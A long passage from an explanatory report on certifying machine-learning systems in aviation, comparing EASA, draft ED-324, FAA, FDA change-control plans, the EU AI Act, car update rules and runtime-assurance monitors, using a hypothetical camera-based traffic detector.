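Much of the repeated work can be automated. EASA describes automated pipelines that build and test models, with version control to ensure that only tested and approved models reach service, but it notes that some steps, such as labelling, cannot be fully automated. In the running example, the quarterly cost would therefore depend heavily on how many new images people have to label and how many unexpected results they have to investigate, and less on computing time.

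### ED-324/ARP6983

EASA's objectives describe what a company should achieve and leave many of the methods to industry standards. The main standard is still in preparation. SAE International and EUROCAE, the European body that publishes standards for aviation electronics, set up a joint committee in 2019. Its first report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), compared existing standards with the needs of machine learning and set out what a new standard would have to contain. The new standard will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

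Publication of ED-324 has been delayed. A first SAE ballot in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. EUROCAE plans to publish supporting information and worked use cases by the end of June 2027, so the first companies to use the standard may have to work without them.

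The draft follows the same W-shaped process as EASA and organises it around the machine learning constituent. This is one or more models and the data processing needed to run them, which a company treats as a single unit for assurance. In the traffic detector, it could consist of the network and the software that cuts images into tiles and normalises their colours. Learning assurance applies inside the constituent, and the existing standards apply outside it. If the tracker is outside, retraining the network leaves it unmodified but affected, in ARP4754B's terms, so the integrator has to test it again.

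The first issue covers only supervised learning, in which people supply the correct answers, and only models that do not adapt in service. It excludes information security and human factors, but separate reports on both are in preparation. SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as ordinary software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A qualified model may still have open problem reports. A detector that sometimes mistakes traffic cones for helicopters could presumably fly with such a report open until a later release corrects the error.

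The authorities will need to recognize ED-324, as they did DO-178C. Recognition would remove one reason for classing a retrained release as a major change, which is that learning assurance is still a new method for most applicants. The releases would remain major because misleading output from the detector would still be hazardous.

### The DAL C ceiling

EASA will initially not accept machine learning at DAL A or B. It cites limited experience in service and the lack, so far, of methods for meeting some objectives at the most critical levels. The draft of ED-324 sets the same limit for aircraft but differs from EASA on ground-based air traffic systems. These systems use separate scales, the software assurance level (SWAL) and the assurance level (AL), on which 1 is the strictest.

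| Highest level allowed | EASA concept paper (2024) | Draft ED-324 (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, supervised learning | DAL C | DAL C |
| Air traffic systems, supervised learning | SWAL 3 or AL 4 | SWAL 2 or AL 3 |
| Unsupervised learning | DAL D, SWAL 4 or AL 5 | Not covered |

A company could therefore develop an air traffic tool to SWAL 2, follow the draft fully, and still have the tool refused under EASA's 2024 policy. EASA has said it will revisit its limits as experience grows.

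For aircraft, the ceiling is set as a DAL rather than a severity, so its effect varies by aircraft type. Valot and colleagues describe both documents as limited to major and minor failure conditions, which is a reasonable summary for large aircraft. On the FAA's scale for light single-engine aeroplanes, however, DAL C is also the usual level for hazardous failures, which is why the detector in the running example fits under the ceiling. A partner that wanted to sell the detector for commuter aeroplanes would normally need DAL B for the same failure, and so could not use the new standard.

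In conventional systems, developers can sometimes lower a component's assurance level by adding an independent component that protects against its failure. EASA does not allow this for items inside a machine learning constituent, so two networks there that check each other would both keep the original level. The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) recommends designing the surrounding system to make the learned part less critical, for instance by adding a conventionally developed safety monitor.

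### What binds anyone, and the ban on learning in service

As of September 2026, none of EASA's documents on machine learning was binding on its own. The most widely used is Issue 02 of the concept paper, published in March 2024, which EASA describes as a first set of objectives and not as definitive guidance. However, where existing rules do not settle a question, EASA can base its expectations for an applicant's project on the concept paper and record them in a certification review item. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that several manufacturers had applied on this basis and that the first approvals were expected by the end of 2025.

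The concept paper sorts applications into levels by who makes the decisions. At Level 1, the system assists a person who decides and acts, as the traffic detector does. At Level 2, the system can act by itself, but a person oversees it and can override it. Issue 02 covers Levels 1 and 2. Level 3, in which the system has full authority, would include a detector that steers an aircraft with nobody on board.

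EASA began to turn this guidance into rules on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The notice, written in response to the EU's AI Act, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation at Levels 1 and 2. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the comment period closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will link the general specifications to the existing regulations for each part of aviation. EASA planned it for 2026 but had not issued it as of September. Until both are in force, neither creates a new legal duty for a supplier of traffic detectors.

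Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June, is also only guidance. It adds Level 3 and further techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. A company can train such a model in a simulator and freeze it before delivery, so reinforcement learning does not necessarily mean learning in flight. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two further ideas in the draft. A system that clearly makes flying safer overall could have its assurance level reduced by one step, within limits, and a company could gather evidence by running a system in the background during real operations.

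EASA explains in *Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale article about the NPA, that certified systems may not learn during operations at this stage. Learning takes place offline, and a company introduces a new model through a controlled and documented change. The company must also monitor the model in service for deviations in performance. EASA's objectives SA-02 and SA-03 concern the data and thresholds for this monitoring.

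Without such a ban, configuration control would break down. If the detectors in the running example adapted to what they saw, the 200 aircraft would soon carry 200 different models. The supplier's test results would not apply to any of them, and in an emergency EASA could not order operators back to an earlier version by its part number. The drawback is that a detector cannot adapt by itself to a new region, even after a hundred flights there. The supplier has to issue any correction as a release to the whole fleet.

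The Military Aviation Authority gives similar advice for British military aircraft. It recommends that early applications use supervised learning on large, high-quality data sets, and that the models then stay fixed and operate within a defined operational design domain. It warns that adaptive systems with safety-related functions would bring "significant certification challenges" until engineers better understand how to assure them, but its notice is guidance and does not forbid such systems.

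Neither authority objects to replacing a frozen model. EASA's statement expects updates, and sets no limit on their number.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

By contrast, the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety sets out principles instead of detailed certification rules, and the agency deals with new questions one project at a time. It records its agreements with the applicant in an issue paper, which serves much the same purpose as EASA's certification review item. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which is static, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first approvals will concentrate on static models that are not updated after deployment. This presumably does not rule out later releases, since a replacement approved as a design change is itself a static model, but the wording shows that the FAA did not have four releases a year in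 mind.

In one early case, Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, used a small neural network for a function that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. The network replaces an algorithm that needed much more computing. Collins chose this function because the risk was low: it is DAL D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion. The company gave the FAA a description of the network and its ODD, the training data and process, and the test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a way to show compliance, which the FAA documented in an approved issue paper.

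The case shows that the existing process can handle a neural network, but it is an easy case because a conventional algorithm exists for the same task. Engineers can in principle calculate the right answer for any input and compare it with the network's output. For a traffic detector, the right answer has to come from people who label images or from another sensor.

The FAA also has doubts about ED-324, because it thinks the draft concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the model that ends up in the aircraft. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of that model and provide evidence for each. These properties include the expected error and the statistical confidence in that figure, how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, how the model behaves inside and outside its ODD, and whether the data cover all valid inputs.

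This approach suits a supplier with frequent releases because the FAA could compare the same measurements from one release to the next. But measurements can mislead if the process behind them is poor. If test images have leaked into the training set, for example, the expected error looks excellent, and only the company's data-handling records would reveal why. A supplier that sells in both markets will probably need both kinds of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that companies may otherwise have to certify the same system twice, at a cost that could keep machine learning out of aircraft altogether.

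Opinions in aviation differ on how much assurance has to change. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, an industry speaker named Ford sees no need to reinvent it, because engineers should verify a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever technology is inside. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, however, states that assurance "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". Ford's argument works best for functions like the Collins one, whose behaviour engineers can test against a known answer. It is less convincing for a camera, which never receives exactly the same image twice.

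### The pilots' objection to black boxes

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that black boxes, meaning systems whose inputs, processing and decisions people cannot understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-critical use in aviation. It also wants AI to meet the same standards as any other system, and pilots to remain the only decision-makers.

EASA agrees about the standards. In the same article, it responds to the concern about opacity with limits on criticality, explanations that help operators understand a system's limitations, human oversight, and monitoring in service. In its concept paper, EASA accepts that a company may not always be able to explain how its model works, and asks the company to reduce the remaining risk by other means. The disagreement is therefore about whether such measures can make up for not understanding the model. Taken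 literally, the association's position would exclude any detector based on a large neural network, even one that finds more aircraft than pilots do.

A frozen model meets part of the demand. Investigators who have the recorded image and the release number can rerun the model and reproduce its output, even if they cannot fully explain it. Engineers can also produce a heatmap of the parts of an image that most influenced a detection, which might show, for example, that the model reacts to the shape of a traffic cone. Neither helps a pilot in flight when the detector misses an aircraft, which is the most dangerous error, because the display shows no detection to explain.

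The association's second demand could affect retraining more directly. It wants companies to use data generated by pilots only with the pilots' collective consent, and only within the scope of the system as originally certified. A supplier that used recordings from daytime flights to help train a model for dusk might then need a new agreement with the pilots as well as approval from EASA.

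## Approving a plan of changes in advance

When a partner applies for the fourth time in a year to install a retrained detector, most of the application will look like the previous three, with new images but the same training method, tests and pass marks. On the second view, the authority should examine the method, tests and pass marks once, together with the kinds of change the company intends to make. The company may then issue any release that fits the plan and passes the tests, without a new approval.

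Medical regulators have gone furthest with this idea. *Data over dialogue* (2025), Joshua Hatherley's PhD thesis on AI in medicine, describes the "update problem" they faced. Their rules suited products that stay the same after approval, such as drugs, and they had to decide whether to authorise only the version of an algorithm they had examined or later versions too. In response, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed predetermined change plans in 2019. Aviation has nothing similar for airborne software, but it has used a related method for navigation data for years.

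### The three parts of an FDA plan

*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) sets out the FDA's detailed recommendations. A manufacturer submits its plan in the application for the device, and the FDA reviews the two together. If they cannot agree on the plan, the manufacturer can withdraw it and the FDA may still authorise the device.

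The first part describes the planned modifications. For each one, the manufacturer gives the reason, the performance it expects and how often it will issue updates. It also states whether all devices will receive the same update and whether people or software will install it. The FDA recommends including only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will make and check each change. It covers four subjects:

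- data management, including how staff will label new data and keep the test data away from the developers;
- retraining, including which parts of the model may change and what will trigger the work, such as a certain amount of new data;
- performance evaluation, with the measurements, statistical tests and pass marks fixed in advance;
- update procedures, including what the manufacturer will tell users, how it will monitor the new version and whether it can return to the old one.

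The FDA expects the manufacturer to compare each new version with both the last version and the original. This guards against small losses in performance that add up over many releases, which can go unnoticed when aircraft software is approved one change at a time. If a version misses a pass mark, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release that change. It may repeat the test only if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted test file.

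The third part is an impact assessment. The manufacturer compares the device with and without each change, sets out the benefits and risks, and explains how the tests deal with the risks. It also has to consider how the changes affect one another and their combined effect.

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software raises an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided that the software still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original did. The manufacturer retrains the model, meets both conditions and releases the update without a new application. In a second scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it starts. The manufacturer needs a new application before it can claim this improvement, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

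### What falls outside a plan

Every change in a plan must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA also excludes most changes to the indications for use, which state the conditions and patients the device is for, because it finds their effects hard to judge in advance. It is more open to changes in the device's input. A plan can cover images from other makes or models of scanner if the manufacturer specifies them. A plan can also cover a group of patients within the original population for whom the manufacturer at first had too little data.

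A change outside the plan falls under the ordinary rules and will often require a new application. Changing the plan itself generally requires one too, because otherwise the manufacturer could relax the acceptance criteria its changes must meet.

Congress gave these plans a specific legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA's guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer must follow its plan once the FDA has authorised it. A release that departs from the plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can respond with measures such as seizure or an injunction.

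Many manufacturers get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a plan, Section 515C requires them to compare theirs with the version that the FDA cleared before any changes under that plan, so they can't use a version that the FDA has never reviewed.

### How many devices have one

Plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, published in December 2025, counted 168 such devices authorised in 2024. Of these, 28 (16.7%) had a plan, including 15 in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. US manufacturers made 17 of the 28. The final guidance appeared only in December 2024, so most of these companies had to work from a draft. The share may have risen since.

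*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) lists the kinds of changes that plans allow: changes to the inputs, such as compatibility with new equipment; changes to the model, through retraining or a new architecture; and slight adaptations of the intended use.

Fibresolve helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Like the traffic detector, it uses a frozen model. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026), the manufacturer retrained the model under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to reach the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for correctly ruling it out. No patient's data could appear in both the training and the test set. The manufacturer also checked that, within subgroups of patients, the new version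 was not worse than the previous one by more than a set margin.

### The EU rule on changes determined in advance

The EU's AI Act contains a similar idea in much less detail. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment (the check that it meets the Act's requirements) after any substantial modification. But for systems that continue to learn after they go on sale, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment.

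A frozen model doesn't "continue to learn", which the European Commission's *Recital 128* explains as adapting automatically. But Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as one that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, so planned retraining of a frozen model probably qualifies for the exception too. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) also describes the exception without limiting it to systems that learn in service. It notes that the Act does not specify how precisely a provider must define the changes, and calls the FDA's plan the most developed model available.

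The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. If a type of device is already on the market by then, it has to comply only once its design changes significantly. Some manufacturers may therefore put off improving an old model.

The exception in Article 43(4) does not apply directly to aviation, so a supplier of traffic detectors cannot rely on it. The AI Act puts aircraft in a separate group of products, to which only a few of its articles apply, and Article 43 is not one of them. When the Commission writes aviation rules for AI safety components, it must take into account the Act's requirements on matters such as data, record-keeping and human oversight. Those requirements are in a different part of the Act from Article 43, and the European Union also states that aviation's existing assessment procedures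 should continue without interference. EASA and the Commission could adopt a similar exception for aviation, but the AI Act does not require them to.

### Software updates in cars

Cars are in the same group as aircraft. Their main rule on updates is *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The software company itemis explains in *UNECE R156* that a manufacturer must pass two assessments. An authority first audits the manufacturer's software update management system, meaning its procedures for preparing, checking and recording updates, and then assesses the vehicle type. Without the audited system, the manufacturer cannot obtain type approval, which it needs before it can sell the vehicle.

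According to the testing company UL, the procedures require the manufacturer to record the hardware and software versions for each vehicle type, identify which software matters for type approval and trace how systems depend on each other. The manufacturer must also be able to restore the previous state if an update fails.

Software that matters for type approval gets an identifier called an RXSWIN, which inspectors can read from the vehicle. UL's example is steering software, which must comply with UN Regulation 79. Under a later version of Regulation 156, manufacturers assign an identifier for each regulation whose approval they assess during updates, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*. They can leave out systems they do not plan to update.

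Suppose a carmaker retrains the camera model behind its lane-keeping function. Its engineers use the approved procedures to decide whether the change affects the steering approval. If it does, the company has to go back to the approval authority; otherwise, the engineers record the version and send out the update. Zastrow (2021), an expert at the carmaker Stellantis, says the aim is to ensure that software "is and stays compliant" with the type approval.

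Under Regulation 156, authorities approve a company's process for handling updates. The regulation does not list permitted changes or set a pass mark for a retrained model. This is closer to the approval of a design organisation under Part 21, which may classify its own changes, than to an FDA plan. For a supplier of frozen models, the regulation's most useful feature is that it links a version identifier that inspectors can read to the approval covering that version. How this should work for parts from other companies is unsettled. In May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the responsible UN group was still discussing whether and how the identifiers should apply to components.

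### Navigation data replaced every 28 days

Aircraft navigation systems depend on databases of runways, routes and radio beacons. This information changes constantly, so countries publish updates on a common 28-day cycle, and an airline may load 13 new databases a year. An authority could not examine every entry each time or treat each new database as a design change.

The FAA approves the process that produces aeronautical data rather than each update. Its *Acceptance of Aeronautical Data Processes and Associated Databases* (2016) explains how companies can use the relevant standard, DO-200B. Once the FAA has accepted a company's process and its compatibility with the equipment, operators can load new data without a change approval. The FAA does not expect approving the database as part of each installation to work well for data that need updating more than once a year. By that measure,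 four releases a year are too many to approve individually.

The data pass through several companies. A country publishes the coordinates of a runway, a data provider collects them, an equipment manufacturer converts them to the format its system uses, and the operator loads the result. At each step, the companies agree on data quality requirements that cover accuracy, resolution, completeness, timeliness and format. The requirements also cover how to trace each item to its source and how strictly to guard against errors.

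The FAA records its acceptance in one of two kinds of letter. A Type 1 letter covers the process alone. The FAA (2023) sent one to Boeing Digital Aviation Solutions and stated that it did not authorise the company to supply data directly to operators. A Type 2 letter also confirms that the data are compatible with particular equipment. The FAA (2021) sent one to GE Aviation that refers to a list of compatible flight management systems by part number.

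A company with a letter must audit itself at least once a year and report within 72 hours any error that could affect safety. Each database needs a release statement that gives the status of the letter and any known departures from the requirements. The FAA must accept any major change to the company's process before the company makes it.

### Could learned parameters count as data?

A frozen model looks a lot like a navigation database. Both are large files of numbers that need frequent replacement, while the code that reads them stays the same. If the FAA accepted a supplier's training process the way it accepts a navigation database supplier's process, the supplier could deliver new parameters in the same way as monthly updates to runway data.

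The present rules do not allow this. The FAA excludes configuration files and "parameter data items" from its guidance on DO-200B. DO-178C defines a parameter data item as a set of values that influences how software behaves without changing the executable code, and this definition fits learned parameters well. The FAA allows for new kinds of aeronautical data that need new policy, so it could in principle extend the method, but there are good technical reasons to hesitate.

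A surveyor can measure the correct value of a runway coordinate, but no measurement could show that one of the detector's 100 million parameters is wrong. The parameter does not represent anything outside the model. A wrong coordinate also endangers only the flights that use that runway, while a changed parameter can affect the output for every image.

Engineers can compare two navigation databases, list the entries that differ and check each one against the published notices. If they compare two versions of a retrained model, they may find that almost every parameter differs, and they can't tell from the list which aircraft the new model will miss. New parameters change the model's method of detecting aircraft, while new navigation data leave the system's method of calculating a route unchanged.

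The comparison with DO-200B works better for the training images. A second person can check whether a label marks a helicopter correctly, and staff can trace an image to the flight it came from and notice if a region is missing. An authority could reasonably review a supplier's process for collecting, labelling and storing images, accept it once, and then audit it every year. Release statements and lists of compatible equipment would also suit models well. The supplier would still have to show how a model trained on good data performs, which an FDA plan has a test for and DO-200B does not.

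### A sample plan for the traffic detector

The following hypothetical plan combines the two. It assumes that EASA or the FAA has already created a legal basis for such plans, because Part 21 would otherwise require each release to be approved as a design change. A partner, as design approval holder, submits the plan with its application for the first version of the detector.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
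| Planned change | Retraining on more images from the same ODD. The camera, network architecture, computer, tracker and intended use stay the same. Up to four releases a year, identical on all aircraft. |
| Data | Two people label each test image independently. A separate team keeps the test set and gives the developers only the overall results. |
| Overall pass mark | At the required range, the detector misses no more than 2% of aircraft, with 95% confidence. |
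| Pass marks by condition | For low sun, haze, snow-covered ground and dark aircraft over forest, the miss rate is no more than 0.5 percentage points above that of the first approved release, and no more than 0.5 above that of the latest. |
| Installation | Boxes stay within 2 pixels of the trained model's. The partner repeats its tests of the tracker, false alerts and timing. |
| Failure | The supplier records the result and does not issue the release. |
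| Update | Each release has its own part number and release statement. Operators can return to the previous release. |
| Impact assessment | The main risks are regressions in rare conditions, confidence values that no longer suit the tracker, and small losses that add up. The pass marks by condition and the installation tests address them. |

Suppose the supplier has collected 40,000 images from flights over snowy mountains. Snow was already in the ODD, but the first training set contained little of it. The plan covers this change, so the supplier retrains the model and runs the tests. The detector now misses fewer aircraft over snow and meets the overall pass mark. But over forest it misses 4.8% of dark aircraft, compared with 4.4% for the latest release and 4.0% for the first. The 0.4-point increase since the latest release is within the margin, but the 0.8-point increase since the first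 is too large. The supplier has to withhold this version, add forest images and try again. If the next version passes, the partner can release it without an application.

Later, the manufacturer stops making the camera, and the partner chooses a replacement with a different lens and sensor. This change is outside the plan, because a good score on test images from the old camera would be weak evidence of how the software performs with the new one. The partner must apply for approval in the usual way, and can at the same time ask the authority to add the new camera to the plan.

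The partner could have avoided the second application if it had known which replacement camera it would use. The original plan could then have named that camera and required a separate set of test images from it, following the FDA's approach to scanners. A clause that allowed any similar camera would be too vague, because nobody could write the tests.

Instead of twelve approvals a year in total, the three partners would each need one approval for their plan, and more only for changes the plan doesn't cover.

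### Can anyone limit the effects of retraining in advance?

The main objection to advance approval is that nobody knows beforehand what retraining will do. If engineers add 40,000 images of snow, they can't tell from the images whether the model will get worse over forest. The impact assessment is then a list of things that might go wrong, and the authority relies on it to approve releases that do not yet exist.

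Supporters can reply that acceptance tests can block a model that got worse over forest even if nobody can explain why it did. An authority that examines each release separately does not know the causes either, and relies on much the same test results. A plan may even be stricter in one respect, because the company commits to the pass marks before it knows the scores. It cannot argue afterwards that better performance over snow justifies a small loss over forest.

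The reply is convincing for conditions that the plan lists, but weaker for others. If a retrained detector started to miss gliders, the sample plan would catch this only if the test set had enough gliders to affect the overall score. An experienced reviewer checking each release might notice the pattern and ask about it. Under the plan, only the company's own staff would see the results before the release flies, and they would be under pressure to deliver. The FDA's exception for repeated tests also lets the manufacturer decide whether a failure was unrelated to the plan. Audits can discourage abuse, but they usually come after the release.

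*Beyond P-Values* (2026) criticises current guidance for not specifying how manufacturers should quantify safety and effectiveness over time. It proposes numerical limits on measures such as the risk of bad outcomes and how well a model's confidence values match its actual accuracy. Regulators could then review a product more often when it comes close to a limit. The sample plan could include a similar rule that a release that only just passes its tests over forest must go to the authority before it flies.

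The tests also need correct answers to compare the model's output with, and companies increasingly use AI to produce these. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) examines language models that evaluate medical software and help to select updates. In its guidance on plans, the FDA asks manufacturers to justify their reference answers, but sets no standard for how accurate such a model must be. The paper proposes that clinicians independently evaluate any update chosen this way. A supplier that used a larger vision model to label its test images would have a similar problem. If that model and the detector both missed the same distant helicopter, the test would count the detector's output as correct. The sample plan therefore has two people label each test image, although people also miss distant helicopters.

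## Containing the model with a monitor and a fallback

Under a predetermined change plan, a company can block a worse release only if its tests show that it is worse. On the third view, the aircraft should carry protection against failures that testing missed. The company thoroughly verifies a simple, conventionally developed runtime monitor and the fallback it triggers. It does this once and bases the safety argument on those two parts. A new model can then perform worse without making the aircraft less safe.

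### How runtime assurance works

This approach, now called runtime assurance, comes from control engineering. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in their paper *ASTM F3269*, trace it to the simplex architecture of 1998, in which a simple controller that engineers can verify protects a more capable one that they cannot. The main aviation document on it is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), or F3269.

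F3269 uses the term "complex function" for the part that nobody has developed to accepted aviation standards, such as a neural network. Four assured components surround it:

1. The input manager checks incoming data. It might discard a compass heading above 360 degrees, for example, or compare independent measurements with each other.
2. The safety monitor compares the complex function's output, or the behaviour of the whole aircraft, with a trigger threshold.
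3. The switch passes on exactly one output, which is normally the complex function's. When the monitor detects a problem, the switch selects the fallback's output instead.
4. The recovery function, or fallback, keeps the aircraft safe until the complex function works properly again, or for the rest of the flight.

ASTM illustrates this with the automatic ground collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16s, where the complex function is the pilot. The system compares the aircraft's path with the terrain. If a crash is imminent, perhaps because the pilot has lost consciousness, an autopilot flies a recovery manoeuvre and then hands back control. The system works regardless of why the aircraft was heading for the ground. It also works equally well with a different pilot, and a supplier would like to be able to replace its model just as easily.

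The trigger threshold has to leave enough time for recovery, so ASTM requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor to the end of the manoeuvre. If two light aircraft fly head-on, each at 60 metres per second, the distance between them shrinks by 240 metres while a monitor waits two seconds for more evidence. A shorter wait causes more false alarms, and ASTM recommends setting an acceptable false alarm rate in the specification.

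The monitor and the fallback each work only under certain conditions. ASTM defines the coverage of the whole arrangement as

D(RTA) = (D(RF₁) ∪ D(RF₂) ∪ …) ∩ (D(M₁) ∪ D(M₂) ∪ …)

Each D(M) is the set of operating points where engineers have shown that a given monitor detects misbehaviour. Each D(RF) is the set where they have shown that a given fallback keeps the aircraft safe. The system has coverage only at points that are in at least one D(M) and at least one D(RF), and ASTM does not allow its use anywhere else. Designers who find a gap must develop another monitor or fallback, or prohibit operation there.

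A monitor and fallback don't necessarily reduce the work of initial certification. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, they need the same assurance level as the job the complex function performs, so those for the traffic detector would need DAL C. The approach saves work later, since one aim of the 2021 edition is to let companies upgrade the complex function after certification with as few changes to the approval as possible.

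Following F3269 does not exempt a release from approval, however. Under Part 21, the authority still decides whether a new release is a major change. A company could argue that retraining is a minor change because the monitor stops every hazardous output, but the authority would have to agree. ASTM wrote F3269 mainly for drones, although it may also suit aircraft with pilots. ASTM also warns designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function.

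### The pilot as fallback

A detector that advises a pilot can have a simple fallback, such as removing a doubtful track from the display or switching itself off and alerting the pilot. Failures can be hazardous when they go unnoticed. With this fallback, a monitor that caught every failure would reduce their severity to minor, because the pilot would know about them.

The pilot then has to find other aircraft by eye, but conditions that keep the camera from detecting them, such as low sun or haze, often keep the pilot from seeing them too. In ASTM's terms, the monitor has coverage in these conditions, but the fallback may not.

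An aircraft with nobody on board needs a fallback other than an onboard pilot. In a study for the FAA, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) examined a hypothetical system that uses cameras to keep an aircraft on the runway centre line after touchdown. They rate both wrong steering and loss of steering as catastrophic. If the monitor rejects the images from every camera, it prevents wrong steering but causes loss of steering, unless the aircraft has another way to steer.

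### Checks on the image

The simplest monitor compares flight conditions with the ODD. For the traffic detector, it would check the time of day, height, bank angle, and the brightness and sharpness of each part of the image. Engineers can write and verify these checks as conventional software. The checks miss novelties such as wildfire smoke and every error the model makes on an ordinary image.

An out-of-distribution detector might catch the smoke. It measures how much an image, or the network's internal response to it, differs from the training data, and rejects the image if the difference is too large. But many of these detectors are machine-learned, so the company would need learning assurance for the monitor as well.

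A model can also be right about an unfamiliar image. Paul and colleagues include a filter for unfamiliar images in their design. They measured the networks' errors on images from a flight simulator rather than the filter's detection rate, but their results show how a filter could go wrong. The table gives the combined squared error in the aircraft's position and heading.

| Training images | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
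|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon only | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| All conditions, including morning | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

A filter that rejected night images would have been very useful for the network trained only on afternoon images. If it had also rejected overcast images, it would have raised false alarms, since the network did just as well on those as on afternoon images. For the network trained on all conditions, the filter should accept night images because they make up a quarter of the training set, yet the error at night is four to six times as large as in the other conditions.

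Paul and colleagues conclude that there is always a chance that a network will give a wrong answer for a normal image it has not seen before, and that a later part of the system may have to catch the error.

### Checks on the output

Comparing the output with a second source can catch such errors. The runway system has cameras on the nose and both wings, each with its own network. The flight management system announces a failure if all three results disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This rule would help if the cameras failed in different ways, for instance because two lenses were dirty. But if the networks are copies of one model, an unusual runway marking could cause the same error in all three, and the system would not announce a failure. A different kind of sensor gives a more independent check, but only of objects it can detect.

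A monitor can also check consistency over time. Real aircraft do not appear in one image and vanish in the next, so the detector's tracker already discards boxes that do not persist. This check cannot catch an error that repeats, and a frozen model that mistakes a mark on the camera window for an aircraft may do so in every image.

The monitor can also check whether a target's movement is physically possible. If a target seems to move 500 metres between two images taken a sixth of a second apart, at least one of the positions is wrong. But a single camera does not measure distance directly. The software has to estimate it, for example from the target's apparent size, so engineers must set loose limits, and many wrong tracks will pass the check.

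Checks on consistency and physical limits need a track to work on, so they cannot detect an aircraft that the model misses completely.

### A false target and a missed glider

Suppose one partner in the running example adds a transponder receiver and a small radar. The monitor points the radar's narrow beam at each camera track to measure its distance.

An insect hits the camera window, and the network classifies the mark as a helicopter less than a kilometre away. The tracker confirms the target because it appears in every image. The monitor points the radar in that direction and removes the track because it gets no echo, which even a small aircraft at that distance would return. If the next release makes this mistake twice as often, the pilot will still not see the false helicopter, so the third view works as intended for errors like this.

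Suppose a glider without a transponder approaches against a background of forest, and the network misses it. There is no track, so the monitor never points the radar at the glider. The receiver picks up no signal either, so every check passes and the display stays empty.

Suppose 700 of every 1,000 aircraft the fleet encounters have transponders, and the network misses 2% of aircraft whether or not they have one. The network misses 20 aircraft, the receiver detects 14 of these, and six remain undetected. If the next release misses 3%, nine remain undetected. The receiver detects 70% of the aircraft the network misses, but the number left undetected still rises by half when the network's miss rate does. The partner therefore needs evidence about missed aircraft for each new model.

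### Safety nets for collision avoidance

The third view works much better when engineers have a complete set of correct answers. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, studied such a case at the German Aerospace Center. Their networks receive the position and movement of another aircraft, rather than detecting it themselves, and advise the pilot which way to turn, climb or descend.

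ACAS X, the planned successor to the current version of TCAS, takes its collision-avoidance advice from tables calculated in advance. Even a reduced version of the tables needs at least 4 gibibytes (GiB) of memory, while a current flight management computer has about half a gigabyte. A neural network can store the tables in far less space, but it gets some entries wrong, and wrong advice could steer an aircraft towards the one it should avoid.

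A safety net corrects those errors. After training, engineers run the network on every situation in the original table and store each one it gets wrong, with the right answer, in a smaller table. In flight, the software checks the smaller table first and uses the network only if the situation is not there. Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for two simplified, open-source versions of the system.

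| | Turn advice | Climb and descent advice |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Correct before corrections | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

Both versions would fit on current aircraft computers. On a desktop processor they took less than a tenth of a millisecond per answer, and the system needs only one answer a second.

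For a company that retrains often, the main benefit is that a poor network is no less safe than a good one, though it needs more corrections, which take up more memory. The corrections fit only the network they were made for, so the company has to produce a new set after retraining, but this work is mechanical and has a clear end.

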